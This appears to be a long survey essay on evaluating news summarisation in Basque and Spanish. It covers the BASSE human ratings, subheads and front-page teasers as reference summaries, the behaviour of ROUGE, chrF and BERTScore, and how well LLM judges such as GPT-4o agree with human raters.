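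The annotators were linguists and engineers who worked on language technology and had rated texts before. Barnes and colleagues avoided anonymous online workers because earlier studies had found that these workers rarely agree about summaries. The annotators scored each summary from 1 to 5 on five criteria.

| Criterion | What earns a 5 | What loses marks |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Sentences that build on one another, with connecting words | A bare list of events |
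| Consistency | Every statement follows from the article | Wrong or invented facts |
| Fluency | No errors of grammar or spelling | Errors, awkward mixing of dialects, the wrong language |
| Relevance | Everything in the summary matters | Repetition, padding, phrases such as "Here is the summary" |
| 5W1H | Every relevant who, what, when, where, why and how | Each one that is missing |

The first four criteria come from SummEval, an English study of summary ratings. Barnes and colleagues added 5W1H because relevance, as they define it, covers only what a summary includes. One true and important sentence can score 5 for relevance while leaving out most of the story.

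In the first round, three annotators rated the subheads and model summaries of ten articles in each language, then compared notes and tightened the guidelines. In the second, they rated the same summaries again. In the third, they rated the summaries of five new articles. Each annotator then rated the summaries of ten more articles alone.

After each round, the team measured annotator agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree completely and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. In Basque, alpha for 5W1H rose from 0.55 to 0.64 and then to 0.72. The second figure may overstate how much the guidelines helped, because the raters had already discussed those summaries, but the third round used new articles. In Spanish, the figures were 0.39, 0.58 and 0.39. Barnes and colleagues attribute the lower Spanish figures to the quality of the summaries. Nearly all were good,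 so raters gave mostly high scores, and alpha corrects heavily for chance when everyone uses the same few scores. On Spanish fluency, the raters gave identical scores 83 to 90 per cent of the time, yet alpha was only 0.34.

### How people rated the subheads

The table gives the average ratings for the subheads and the human-written summaries.

| Criterion | Basque subheads | Basque human summaries | Spanish subheads | Spanish human summaries |
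|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 3.70 | 4.77 | 4.60 | 4.91 |
| Consistency | 4.79 | 4.94 | 4.85 | 4.88 |
| Fluency | 4.97 | 4.85 | 4.93 | 4.80 |
| Relevance | 4.56 | 4.51 | 4.32 | 4.48 |
| 5W1H | 2.80 | 4.69 | 2.01 | 4.34 |
| Average | 4.16 | 4.75 | 4.14 | 4.68 |

Subheads are well written and accurate. They scored higher than the annotators' summaries on fluency in both languages and marginally higher on relevance in Basque, but they did badly on 5W1H. Under the guidelines, a 2 means that a summary answers only one or two of the six questions, and a 3 means that it lacks several relevant answers. The typical Spanish subhead therefore answers one or two, and the typical Basque subhead not many more. The average model summary scored much higher on this criterion, at 4.06 in Basque and 4.18 in Spanish.

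On the four older criteria alone, the Basque subheads average 4.51 and the Spanish ones 4.68, against 4.77 for human summaries in both languages. Without 5W1H, an evaluator would probably have called the subheads adequate and missed the problem.

Oddly, Spanish subheads scored much higher for coherence than Basque ones, probably because of a rule in the rating guidelines. Raters did not mark down subheads of only one sentence for lacking connecting words. The average *El País* subhead is one sentence long and the average Basque one is three, so the Basque texts had more chances to lose marks. If the rated Basque subheads included the title, as they do in the released corpus, that would help explain the extra sentences.

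Length probably accounts for much of the 5W1H gap too. Barnes and colleagues report that subheads are 10 to 100 times shorter than their articles, while human and model summaries are typically about 6 times shorter. On average, subheads have about 35 tokens in Basque and 23 in Spanish, while human summaries have 118 and 155. Twenty-three tokens leave little room for detail about who, what, when, where, why and how. BASSE has no human summaries as short as a subhead, so it can't be used to separate the effect of length from that of the writer's purpose.

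The human scores also need some caution because the annotators who rated the summaries also wrote the human ones, although on the first articles they rated only one another's. They knew that 5W1H was a criterion and presumably wrote with it in mind. But that could hardly explain gaps of 1.9 points in Basque and 2.3 in Spanish on a five-point scale. In the third round, the raters in both languages also agreed more on 5W1H than on any other criterion.

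### What a subhead is for

A subhead sits between the headline and the article, so it can leave the main event to the headline and the details to the article. Its job is to keep people reading. Narayan and colleagues made a similar point about headlines, which they thought were meant to draw people into the story. They thought the BBC's introductory sentence was different because it describes what the article is about.

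One of the *Berria* articles in BASSE reports a sexual assault during the local festival in Etxebarri, a town in Biscay. The town council called off the day's events, hundreds of people gathered in protest, and the police opened an investigation but had arrested nobody. The headline says, roughly, that hundreds of residents condemned the assault in Etxebarri. A subhead saying only that the council had called off the events would work beneath that headline, but as a summary it would leave out what had happened and where.

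The bullet points in the English datasets have the same fault. Zhang and colleagues cite a *Daily Mail* story about a £140,000 pink handbag set with rubies. The bullet points say that the bag is exclusive, that experts think it a good investment and that two celebrities like the brand. They leave out the price and the rubies, and they name the maker only in the last line. A freelance writer's summary of the story begins with the maker and gives the price in its first sentence.

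Zhang and colleagues found that people rated the references in CNN/Daily Mail and XSum below the output of most of the automatic systems. Raters judged only 37 per cent of the XSum references faithful to the article, compared with 97 per cent of the summaries from the best instruction-trained model, which was given no examples. One reason is probably that XSum removes the BBC's first sentence from the article to make the reference, so a fact that appears only in that sentence has no support in the remaining text. The Basque subheads seem largely free of this fault, scoring 4.79 out of 5 for consistency, so poor references in one corpus are not enough to show that those in another are poor.

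Poor references also undermine evaluation and prompting. Systems with higher ROUGE scores against the XSum references tended to be slightly less faithful. When Zhang and colleagues used the freelance writers' summaries as references instead, systems with higher ROUGE scores tended to be more faithful. Showing the best model five XSum references as examples cut its faithfulness from 97 to 77 per cent.

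### The case for subheads

Supporters of using subheads as summaries can point out that they are real Basque written by professional journalists. Their fluency rating of 4.97 supports this, and a translated set could not easily match it. This is a considerable advantage for a language whose translated tests contain errors such as "I like the vessel myself".

Using a news subhead as the reference can penalize a better summary for being longer, even when the subhead is written in good Basque. Scores such as ROUGE often combine the share of the reference's words that appear in the output with the share of the output's words that appear in the reference, usually by taking their harmonic mean. Suppose a subhead has 35 words and a system writes a good 118-word summary that includes all of them. The shares are 1 and about 0.3, so the summary scores 0.46. A second system writes a 35-word summary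 that covers far less of the story but has 25 words in common with the subhead, and it scores 0.71.

News subheads are a fair reference when the task is to write something equally short. Narayan and colleagues designed XSum for that kind of task, a single sentence that answers the question "What is the article about?" But subheads are a poor reference when researchers use them to test for a fuller summary, which is what most people mean when they ask a chatbot to summarise an article.

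The second argument for subheads is scale. At Zhang and colleagues' rate of $4 each, summaries for all 22,525 *Berria* articles would cost about $90,000 and take 4,500 to 5,600 hours to write. That is a strong reason to use subheads for training, but a test needs far fewer items. Dahan, Kidron and Stanovsky (2026), in *Leveraging Digitized Newspapers to Collect Summarization Data in Low-Resource Languages*, collected only 30 summaries per language for their test because earlier research suggested that 30 could be enough to compare models on news. Thirty freelance summaries would cost $120 at the same rate. Testing on more subheads would not make up for the facts they leave out, because these omissions are systematic and don't cancel out over thousands of items the way random errors tend to.

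*Berria*'s Creative Commons licence is a better argument, since it lets anyone copy and adapt the newspaper's articles if they credit it and share the result on the same terms. Most newspapers don't allow this, so the MLSUM team released links instead of text. However, the *BasqueSumm* page gives a stricter licence that bars commercial use. For the *El País* articles, Barnes and colleagues rely on the open licence attached to MLSUM, although the MLSUM team was wary of redistributing the text.

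A crawl of *Berria*'s open website would include articles and subheads together, so a model trained on it might reproduce a subhead from memory instead of summarizing the article.

The remaining argument for using subheads is that a weak reference may seem better than none, and before 2025 Basque had no large summarisation set of any kind. This argument has lost much of its force for Basque, because BASSE contains 150 human-written summaries, 75 of them in Basque. For Norwegian, *Benchmarking Abstractive Summarisation*, by Touileb, Mikhailov and colleagues, provides three summaries by native speakers for each news article, in both written forms of the language. Both projects needed people who could write and judge summaries, and somebody to pay them. Researchers working on a language that has an online newspaper but no such people might still have only subheads. They could at least use them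 to test one-sentence summaries, and could add the title to each subhead, as *BasqueSumm* does.

### One newspaper, one kind of text

A corpus built from a single newspaper reflects that paper's style. In MLSUM, articles are about 39 times as long as their summaries in Spanish (*El País*), 66 times in Russian (*Moskovskij Komsomolets*) and 14 times in Turkish (Internet Haber). Because each language is represented by one newspaper, the effect of the language on these ratios can't be separated from the effect of the paper's style. BASSE has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its *El País* articles are longer on average than its *Berria* articles and have single-sentence subheads, so some of the difference between the Spanish and Basque 5W1H scores may come from editorial style.

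DACSA gives a rough idea of how much newspapers differ within one language. Segarra and colleagues set aside the smaller sources to test systems on newspapers that were not in the training data. In Catalan, articles from these newspapers average 35 sentences, compared with 17 in the training set. In Spanish, they average 16, compared with 24. Researchers would find it hard to set up such a test for Basque, because the corpus has only one source, *Berria*. A system that did well on that corpus might have learned to summarise Basque or merely to imitate the newspaper's style.

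All of these sets also consist of news. Barnes and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to other texts, because news reports tend to be direct, avoid negative sentences and state who did what and where. Council minutes or a patient's discharge letter may leave much of this unstated. The five criteria would probably still work, with some changes to 5W1H, but a model that summarises *Berria* well may do poorly on a rental contract.

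### Front-page teasers

Dahan and colleagues propose using *front-page teasers* as references instead of subheads. A teaser is a short text on the front page of a printed newspaper that describes a story inside and gives its page number. It looks much like a subhead, but it has to stand alone because the article is on another page. Some teasers cover several related stories, which subheads seldom do.

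Their method uses a program to search the front page text for phrases such as "page 5" and then compare each teaser with the articles on that page to find the ones it describes. They collected 30 teasers by hand in each of seven languages, including Icelandic, Estonian and Greek, which took an average of nine newspaper issues per language. They then automated the process for *Hadashot*, a Hebrew daily, using issues from 1984 to 1993. This produced 7,774 summaries, of which 3,869 describe more than one article.

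Two people with more than five years' experience in journalism rated 400 of the Hebrew teasers. The scores, out of 5, changed with length.

| Criterion | Under 25 words | 25–50 words | 50–100 words | Over 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 4.31 | 4.47 | 4.63 | 4.88 |
| Consistency | 4.75 | 4.73 | 4.68 | 4.32 |
| Fluency | 4.36 | 4.74 | 4.91 | 4.98 |
| Relevance | 3.29 | 3.90 | 4.20 | 4.30 |

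Relevance here means how much of the important information a teaser contains, so it is closer to BASSE's 5W1H than to BASSE's relevance. Short teasers have much the same weakness as subheads. For teasers under 50 words, missing information accounted for 70 per cent of the reasons raters gave for scores below 4, and another 11 per cent were that the teaser was mainly a quotation.

Still, teasers of 25 to 50 words scored 3.90, while the Basque subheads, at around 35 tokens, scored 2.80 on 5W1H. The raters, languages and definitions all differ, so this is only a hint that purpose matters as well as length. Teasers have a clearer practical advantage over *El País* subheads, because a researcher can keep only the longer ones. Of the Hebrew teasers, 2,382 have more than 100 words.

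A teaser also reflects an editor's choice of facts, and a good summary may choose others. When Dahan and colleagues used teasers to test three language models, the outputs were mostly faithful to the articles but did much less well at covering what was in the teasers. DeepSeek-R1's Estonian summaries scored 4.91 for consistency with the article and 3.35 for coverage of the teaser. Dahan and colleagues conclude that models struggle to capture everything in the reference, but the model and the editor may equally have made different, reasonable choices about which facts to include.

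The method suits some languages with little text online, because many national libraries have scanned old newspapers. The automatic steps don't need a strong language model. Matching teasers to articles by shared words, giving rare words more weight, was right 86 per cent of the time in Hebrew, compared with 90 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. Hebrew words take many forms, as Basque words do, so the simple method might well work in Basque too.

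In a check of 102 front-page texts, 95 per cent of those the program picked out were real teasers, but it missed 15 per cent of the teasers, mostly because the scanning software had labelled them as picture captions. Because of copyright, Dahan and colleagues released only instructions for rebuilding the Hebrew set from the library's archive, not the text itself. The approach is also of little use for languages that fell out of use before the twentieth century, when front-page teasers became common. A system tested on *Hadashot* summarises only news from the 1980s and early 1990s.

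Teasers also appear in Basque. The 8 October front page of *Berria* (2025) directs readers to pages 2 and 3 for a story about a rally planned for 27 December. According to the teaser, a council of Basque-language organisations wants to bring thousands of people together in the Bilbao Arena to give the language a new revival, which covers who, what, when, where and why. The next teaser, for pages 4 and 5, is a quotation from an interview with the owner of a farmhouse, a kind that the Hebrew raters marked down. Basque was not among the seven languages that Dahan and colleagues studied. Finding out which kind *Berria* prints more often would require a count over many issues.

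## Automatic scoring methods designed for English

A program has to compare the system's summary with the reference, whether that is a subhead, a teaser or a summary by a hired writer. Most researchers use ROUGE, a family of word-overlap formulas that Lin (2004) proposed in *ROUGE*. Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *References Matter*, found ROUGE in 79 per cent of the summarisation papers they reviewed from recent NLP conferences. BERTScore, which uses a neural network to compare meanings, came next at 44 per cent.

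Automatic scoring methods designed for English are cheap and fairly easy to adapt to other languages, but few researchers have checked whether their scores agree with human readers' judgments in a language like Basque.

### What the formulas count

ROUGE-1 counts single words. If a system's summary has s words, the reference has r words and the two share m words, then

precision = m / s

recall = m / r

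F1 = 2m / (s + r)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are. ROUGE-2 calculates these scores from pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-3 from runs of three. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them.

F1 heavily penalizes long summaries when the reference is short. The 118-word summary in the earlier subhead example included all 35 words of the subhead but scored only 0.46, the maximum for a text of that length (70/153). A 35-word text would score higher with 17 matches, fewer than half its words. The effect is stronger in Spanish, where references average 23 tokens and summaries 155. A 155-token summary can score at most 0.258, and a 23-token text scores higher with six matches, which could all be common words such as *de*, *la* and *que*.

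Word endings can also lower scores. The English phrases "in the house" and "from the house" share two of their three words, so their F1 is 0.67. In Basque the same phrases are the single words *etxean* and *etxetik*, which don't match, so their F1 is 0. A changed ending lowers ROUGE-2 more, because neither of the two word pairs containing that word will match.

The metric chrF avoids some of this by comparing runs of characters instead of words. In runs of three letters, *etxean* becomes *etx*, *txe*, *xea* and *ean*, while *etxetik* becomes *etx*, *txe*, *xet*, *eti* and *tik*. Two runs match, so the F1 is 4/9, about 0.44. The full metric combines runs of several lengths. Maja Popović introduced chrF in 2015 for scoring translations, and Machine Translate, an online reference on translation software, recommends character matching for languages whose words take many forms. However, chrF also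 gives some credit to unrelated words with similar spellings.

BERTScore compares a summary with a reference by meaning, so it doesn't need matching words or letters. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers that reflects its use in context, and tokens with similar meanings get similar numbers. The program pairs each token in the summary with the most similar token in the reference, and the average similarity is BERTScore precision. Pairing each reference token with the most similar summary token gives recall. "Cancelled" and "called off" can score well together, provided that the model handles the language well. For Basque and Spanish, Barnes and colleagues replaced the English model with multilingual BERT, which was trained on about a hundred languages.

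BERTScore values are hard to interpret on their own. Palen-Michel and Lignos (2025), in *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages*, asked several models to summarise Georgian news articles. About 75 per cent of Mixtral's output was in English, yet it scored 81 out of 100 on BERTScore, compared with 88 for Aya-101, which answered in Georgian. ROUGE-L separated the two much more clearly, with scores of 5 for Mixtral and 20 for Aya-101.

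### Methods that scarcity removes

Barnes and colleagues took their list of metrics from SummEval, a study of English summarisation, but had to drop six that rely on English models or specialised English training data: BLANC, S3, SummaQA, MoverScore, Sentence Mover's Similarity and SUPERT. SummaQA, for example, generates questions from the article and checks whether the summary answers them. BLANC measures how much a summary helps a language model guess missing words in the article.

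BLANC, SummaQA and SUPERT need no reference summary, so they would be most useful in a language whose only references are newspaper subheads. But the shortage of Basque data that makes good references scarce also rules out several of the methods that don't need them.

METEOR, a translation metric, normally matches synonyms and words with the same stem, but the version that Barnes and colleagues could run in Basque only converts the text to lower case. It lacks the stem matching that would have helped most with *etxean* and *etxetik*. CIDEr, another metric, kept its stemming step because somebody had already written a Basque *stemmer*, a program that cuts off word endings. In a language without a stemmer, CIDEr would lose that step too.

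A multilingual model can sometimes replace the English one. Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025), in *Beyond N-Grams*, ran MoverScore with multilingual BERT in eight languages. Its scores agreed only weakly with human ratings in all eight, so Barnes and colleagues probably didn't lose much by leaving MoverScore out for Basque.

Even ROUGE has had problems outside English. *Conceptual Text Summarizer* (2017), a study of Persian summaries, reported that the original ROUGE program did not support Unicode, the standard for representing the world's scripts, and gave Persian summaries unrealistically high scores. Mondshine and colleagues warn that some versions of ROUGE still handle non-Latin scripts badly. Basque avoids this problem because it uses the Latin alphabet.

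### How the scores compared with human ratings

A metric is useful for comparing systems if it puts them in roughly the same order as people do. Barnes and colleagues tested this with *rank correlation*. They treated each combination of a model and a prompt as one system, then ranked the systems once by their average human rating and once by their metric score. Spearman's rank correlation compares the two orders:

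ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of systems and d is the difference between a system's two ranks. Suppose people rank three systems A, B, C and a metric ranks them B, A, C. The differences are 1, 1 and 0, so ρ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. Identical orders give 1, unrelated orders give about 0, and reversed orders give −1.

The table shows the results for three metrics.

| Criterion | BERTScore precision, Basque | BERTScore precision, Spanish | ROUGE-2, Basque | ROUGE-2, Spanish | chrF, Basque | chrF, Spanish |
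|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.746 | 0.774 | 0.630 | 0.245 | −0.269 | −0.157 |
| Consistency | 0.065 | 0.322 | 0.223 | 0.435 | 0.190 | −0.233 |
| Fluency | 0.243 | −0.051 | 0.677 | −0.071 | 0.108 | 0.131 |
| Relevance | 0.737 | 0.801 | 0.534 | 0.020 | −0.032 | −0.105 |
| 5W1H | −0.395 | −0.736 | 0.069 | −0.136 | 0.523 | 0.543 |

BERTScore precision did best overall. It correlated strongly with coherence and relevance in both languages but negatively with 5W1H, so the systems it ranked highest tended to leave out more of the story. Precision measures only what a summary includes, so omitting where an event happened doesn't lower the score. A team that chose a Basque summariser by this score alone would probably get one that writes well-organised summaries but misses important facts.

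Some of BERTScore's success may come from the length and format of the summaries. In Basque, length alone had a correlation of −0.887 with relevance, stronger than that of any other metric, because raters marked down long summaries for padding and repetition. Format probably affected coherence in a similar way. The 5W1H prompt often produced lists, which the rating guidelines penalised, and its summaries averaged 2.62 for coherence in Basque, compared with 3.61 to 3.82 for the other prompts. A metric that gave low scores to lists would therefore get much of the ranking right, but it might not distinguish between two systems that both write ordinary paragraphs.

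chrF ought to suit Basque because it copes with changing word endings. In practice it did worse than ROUGE-2 on every criterion except 5W1H. Its good result there may again be a matter of length, since a longer summary both covers more of the story and shares more character runs with the reference.

No metric tracked factual consistency well in both languages. The average absolute correlation was only 0.201 in Basque and 0.257 in Spanish. The strongest correlation in Spanish was −0.617, for the share of three-word sequences in a summary that don't appear in the article, so systems that copied more tended to make fewer errors. The weak correlations are unsurprising, because ROUGE and BERTScore compare a summary with the reference and never with the article. For example, the police in the Etxebarri story had arrested nobody, but changing a summary to say they had arrested one man would alter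 only a word or two and barely affect its overlap with the reference.

Barnes and colleagues note that earlier English work found better results for consistency, and suggest that current models make subtler errors. The human ratings are also a weak standard for consistency, because annotators agreed less on it than on any other criterion in the final shared round.

### Why the Basque results often look better

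English metrics do not always work worse in languages with less data. Basque has less data than Spanish, but the metrics' average correlation, ignoring the sign, was higher in Basque for three of the five criteria. It was 0.548 in Basque and 0.454 in Spanish for coherence, 0.367 and 0.164 for fluency, and 0.501 and 0.358 for relevance. Spanish had the higher average for consistency and 5W1H. The largest differences were in fluency, where ROUGE-1 had a correlation of 0.556 in Basque and −0.280 in Spanish.

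The most likely explanation is that nearly all the Spanish summaries were fluent. Of the 20 Spanish systems, 19 had average fluency ratings between 4.83 and 5.00 on a five-point scale. The exception, at 2.69, was Claude with the "tldr" prompt, which often answered in English. The other 19 were so close that small differences between raters can change their order, which no metric can predict. The Basque averages ranged from 2.30 to 4.61, a wide enough spread for the order of the systems to be meaningful.

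So the fluency results are weak evidence that ROUGE suits Basque better than Spanish. They mostly show that automatic scoring is easier when some systems are plainly bad. Casola and colleagues found a similar pattern in English, where automatic scores agreed less with people on summaries by LLMs than on summaries by older, weaker systems. If newer models write Basque as fluently as the models in BASSE wrote Spanish, ROUGE-2's correlation of 0.677 would probably fall too.

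### Twenty systems per language

Each of these correlations is based on only 20 systems, five models with four prompts each. The study also reports Kendall's correlation, which is the share of system pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently. Twenty systems make 190 pairs, and ROUGE-2's Kendall correlation with coherence in Basque, 0.453, is consistent with the rankings agreeing on 138 pairs and disagreeing on 52.

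Barnes and colleagues give no confidence intervals. By a standard approximation, the 95 per cent interval for a correlation of 0.677 with 20 systems is about 0.3 to 0.9, and the interval for ROUGE-2's correlation of −0.071 with Spanish fluency is about −0.5 to 0.4. These intervals barely overlap, so the difference between the languages is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The gap between 0.746 and 0.774 for BERTScore and coherence is far too small to be meaningful.

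The true uncertainty is probably larger still, because four systems that share one model aren't independent. The study also includes 240 correlations for automatic metrics (24 metrics, five criteria and two languages). If none of the metrics were related to the ratings, about a dozen correlations would still be above 0.45 or below −0.45 by chance. A result that appears in both languages, such as the correlation between BERTScore precision and coherence, is more reliable than one that appears in only one.

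### Do word endings matter in practice?

Mondshine and colleagues tested the argument about word endings more directly by choosing two languages from each of four types. In *isolating* languages, such as Yoruba, words seldom change form. In *agglutinative* languages, such as Turkish and Basque, a word is a chain of separable pieces, each with its own meaning. In *fusional* languages, one ending can carry several meanings. In Spanish *habló* ("he or she spoke"), for example, *-ó* marks both the past tense and the person. They divided fusional languages into two types, low and high, according to how far the pieces merge.

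They had GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 summarise 400 news articles per language and deliberately damaged a third of the summaries so that quality would vary. People then rated coherence and completeness from 1 to 4. The table shows how well three metrics agreed with the coherence ratings. These correlations compare scores summary by summary, so they are much lower than BASSE's and the two sets aren't comparable.

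| Language type | Languages | ROUGE-1, whole words | ROUGE-1, words split into pieces | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating | Chinese, Yoruba | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Agglutinative | Japanese, Turkish | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Low fusional | Spanish, Ukrainian | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| High fusional | Arabic, Hebrew | −0.25 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

ROUGE-1 did worst in Arabic and Hebrew, where it tended to give better summaries lower scores. It did best in the agglutinative languages, which are the closest in structure to Basque. One possible reason is that word endings make every system lose about the same share of matches, which would lower their scores without changing their ranking. That would fit the BASSE results, in which ROUGE-2 ranked Basque systems reasonably well despite the endings.

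Japanese had a single rater and 188 annotations, while every other language had at least 1,284 annotations, so the result for agglutinative languages comes mostly from Turkish. ROUGE-1's correlation was slightly lower in the agglutinative languages (0.11) than in the isolating ones (0.15).

Splitting words into pieces before counting helped in Arabic and Hebrew but made the coherence results worse in Turkish and Japanese. The splitting software may cut Turkish words in the wrong places. Basque researchers would therefore need to check against human ratings whether splitting helps in Basque.

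COMET, a neural metric trained on human ratings of translations, performed best of the three in the fusional languages, and Mondshine and colleagues recommend moving to metrics of this kind. BASSE did not include COMET, so it is unknown how well the metric works for Basque summaries.

### What a weak reference does to a score

The quality of the references can matter as much as the metric's formula. The clearest evidence comes from English, though some of it is dated. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues compared metrics with human ratings of GPT-3 and other models of that time. With XSum's unreliable references, the Kendall correlation with faithfulness was −0.27 for ROUGE-L and −0.23 for BERTScore, but ROUGE-L's correlation with coherence was 0.71. They concluded that metrics agree with people on the qualities that the references have.

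If this holds for Basque, scores based on subheads should be least reliable for completeness, where raters found the subheads weakest. BASSE reports no separate correlations with subheads as the references, so its results don't show whether this is true.

Gigant, Guinaudeau and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems*, degraded English reference summaries by replacing them with three random sentences from the source document. The more references they replaced, the less ROUGE-1 agreed with human ratings of relevance. They proposed a score that needs no reference. It weights each word or phrase in the document by how distinctive it is, then adds up the weights of those in the summary, with a penalty for length.

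On SummEval's news summaries, adding this score to ROUGE-1 raised the correlation with relevance from 0.59 to 0.80. On long government reports, where ROUGE-1 already did well, it lowered the correlation from 0.92 to 0.85. The method needs only a collection of documents to count words in, and Basque has such collections. But Gigant and colleagues tested it only in English, and it matches whole words, so Basque word endings could weaken it.

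Good references can also produce unreliable rankings when there is only one per article. Casola and colleagues used 100 English news articles with 11 human-written references each. They picked references at random, ranked 20 systems by their scores, and repeated this 100 times. With one reference per article, the ROUGE rankings agreed only weakly to moderately with one another, so the choice of reference could change which system ranked first. When ROUGE used the best match among several references, it needed 5 to 10 of them to be as stable as BERTScore was with one. However, BERTScore was unstable on a smaller set of texts from 12 genres.

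Most articles in BASSE have only one human-written summary, so the ROUGE correlations could change if other people wrote the references. This adds to the uncertainty from the small number of systems. Barnes and colleagues chose to spend their budget on more articles instead of more summaries of each one.

Results on English news don't reliably carry over to other kinds of text. *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 metrics with human ratings on seven English datasets, without using reference summaries. ROUGE-L reached a correlation of 0.55 on news. BLEU, a translation metric that also counts shared words, had a correlation of −0.61 with accuracy on scientific papers, and BERTScore had one of −0.46 on government reports.

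Most languages have no human ratings to check automatic scores against. Palen-Michel and Lignos had none for the less-resourced languages in their study, so they relied on automatic scores. mT5, a small older model that they trained on news summaries in many languages, beat much larger LLMs on ROUGE and BERTScore. In Khmer, its ROUGE-L was 31.3, while the best LLM scored 15.0. The reference summaries were descriptions published with the articles, usually about two sentences long, and mT5 had trained on thousands of texts of that kind.

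The LLMs may really be poor at summarising Khmer, and some of the smaller ones answered partly in English. But mT5 may have scored well because it had learned to imitate the references. Zhang and colleagues had seen this in English, where ROUGE-L favoured systems trained on the reference summaries over LLMs that people rated more highly. Palen-Michel and Lignos could not tell which explanation was right because they could not afford a substantial human evaluation, which would have cost thousands of dollars. When they used a language model as the judge, it favoured one of the larger LLMs over mT5.

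## Language models as judges in low-resource languages

Palen-Michel and Lignos are among the researchers who use an *LLM judge*, a large language model that grades the output of other systems. An LLM judge doesn't depend on matching words, and it needs no stemmer or word list.

### How a judge scores a summary

Barnes and colleagues tested seven judges on BASSE, their set of human-rated summaries. Their prompt is typical, and has five parts:

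- general directions, which tell the model to act as a fair judge, write feedback and then give a whole number from 1 to 5;
- the request that the summarising system received, including the article;
- the summary to grade;
- a reference answer, here a summary written by a person, which the prompt describes as worth a 5;
- a *rubric*, which describes what earns each score on one criterion.

A program then extracts the number from the reply. The judge handles one criterion at a time, so fully rating a summary takes five runs. On consistency, for example, the rubric gives a 5 to a summary with no factual errors, a 4 to one with a single error and a 3 to one with several. If a summary of the Etxebarri story wrongly reported an arrest, a good judge would give it a 4.

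Other designs leave out the reference, or show the judge two answers and ask which is better. This second design is called *pairwise* judging.

### The attraction and the circularity

A language model judge can grade thousands of summaries overnight, without anyone recruiting or training raters. Judges have also done well in English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of how researchers use judges, cites a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues in which GPT-4's judgments matched people's more than 80 per cent of the time. For a team with no money for human ratings, the alternative is often a score based on how many words a summary shares with a newspaper subhead.

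Languages with few raters usually have little training text as well. A language model used as a judge is trained on the same small supply of text as the systems it grades, so it may make the same mistakes. For example, one Latxa model produced *totame*, a nonexistent word, as a dialect form of the Basque word for "tomato". A judge trained on little text in that dialect has no way to detect the error.

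Few models write low-resource languages well, so the best available judge is often one of the systems being tested. Its scores may then be biased, because models tend to overrate their own text.

### Judges in BASSE

None of the seven judges officially supported evaluation in Basque or Spanish. Barnes and colleagues wrote the directions and rubrics in English because several models struggled to follow them otherwise. They compared the judges with the human ratings in the same way as the automatic metrics. The table gives Spearman correlations for four of the judges: OpenAI's closed models GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and the open-weight models Selene Mini and Qwen2.5.

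| Criterion | GPT-4o, Spanish | GPT-4o, Basque | GPT-4o mini, Basque | Selene Mini, Basque | Qwen2.5 72B, Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.722 | 0.909 | 0.790 | 0.231 | 0.196 |
| Consistency | 0.105 | 0.574 | 0.509 | 0.291 | 0.064 |
| Fluency | −0.055 | 0.761 | 0.467 | 0.088 | 0.183 |
| Relevance | 0.218 | 0.512 | −0.097 | −0.148 | −0.375 |
| 5W1H | 0.876 | 0.859 | 0.874 | 0.812 | 0.676 |

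In Basque, GPT-4o did better than every automatic metric on all criteria except relevance, which summary length predicted better. Its result for consistency is the most useful, because no metric had a correlation above 0.455 in absolute value. Unlike ROUGE and BERTScore, GPT-4o is given the article being summarized.

The lead on coherence is less certain. With 20 systems, a correlation of 0.909 has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.78 to 0.96, which includes the 0.814 reached by the best metric, a version of BERTScore.

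The open judges mostly failed, except on 5W1H. The large versions of Qwen2.5 and of Prometheus 2, a model trained specifically to grade, did about as badly as the small ones. The open judges' success on 5W1H may come partly from a known bias of LLM judges towards longer answers. In BASSE, human raters tended to give longer Basque summaries higher scores on 5W1H (a correlation of 0.420) and lower scores on relevance (−0.887). A judge that simply favored long summaries would therefore do fairly well on 5W1H and badly on relevance, as both Qwen models did. Length bias can't be the whole explanation, because all the open judges predicted human scores on 5W1H in Basque better than length did.

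The human ratings for fluency and consistency in Spanish were too close together for any judge to recover their order, a problem that also affected the metrics. GPT-4o's poor results on these two criteria therefore probably don't mean that it knows less Spanish than Basque.

GPT-4o also wrote a fifth of the summaries that it graded. Human raters liked its summaries best on average in both languages, so any bias towards its own text would have raised its correlation with them. Barnes and colleagues didn't test for this, but one could by removing the four GPT-4o systems and ranking the remaining 16.

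The judges also had the help of a human-written summary as an example of a score of 5, and such summaries aren't available in many languages. BASSE has no results for judges given no reference, or given a subhead instead.

### Newer judges in Basque

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and later studies have tried its successors. In *Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Arana, Etxaniz and colleagues (2025) built Basque systems that answer questions about pictures. They compared their two best, one based on Latxa and one on Llama 3.1, on 199 images, each with an open question in Basque. Four native speakers and GPT-5 used the same criteria to choose the better answer in each pair or declare a tie. The table shows the percentage of each verdict. The speakers could not reach a verdict on the remaining 3 per cent.

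| Verdict | Native speakers | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Latxa-based system better | 23.1 | 31.4 |
| Tie | 53.8 | 36.7 |
| Llama-based system better | 20.5 | 31.8 |

Both sets of verdicts lead to the same conclusion, that the two systems are about equally good. The verdicts on individual answers matched less well. Arana and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

Kappa compares the share of items on which two raters agree with the share on which they would agree by chance. It was 0.33 between GPT-5 and the speakers, and 0.43 among the speakers. Calculating back from the table gives about 56 per cent agreement between GPT-5 and the speakers, compared with about 34 per cent expected by chance, and about 66 per cent agreement between two speakers.

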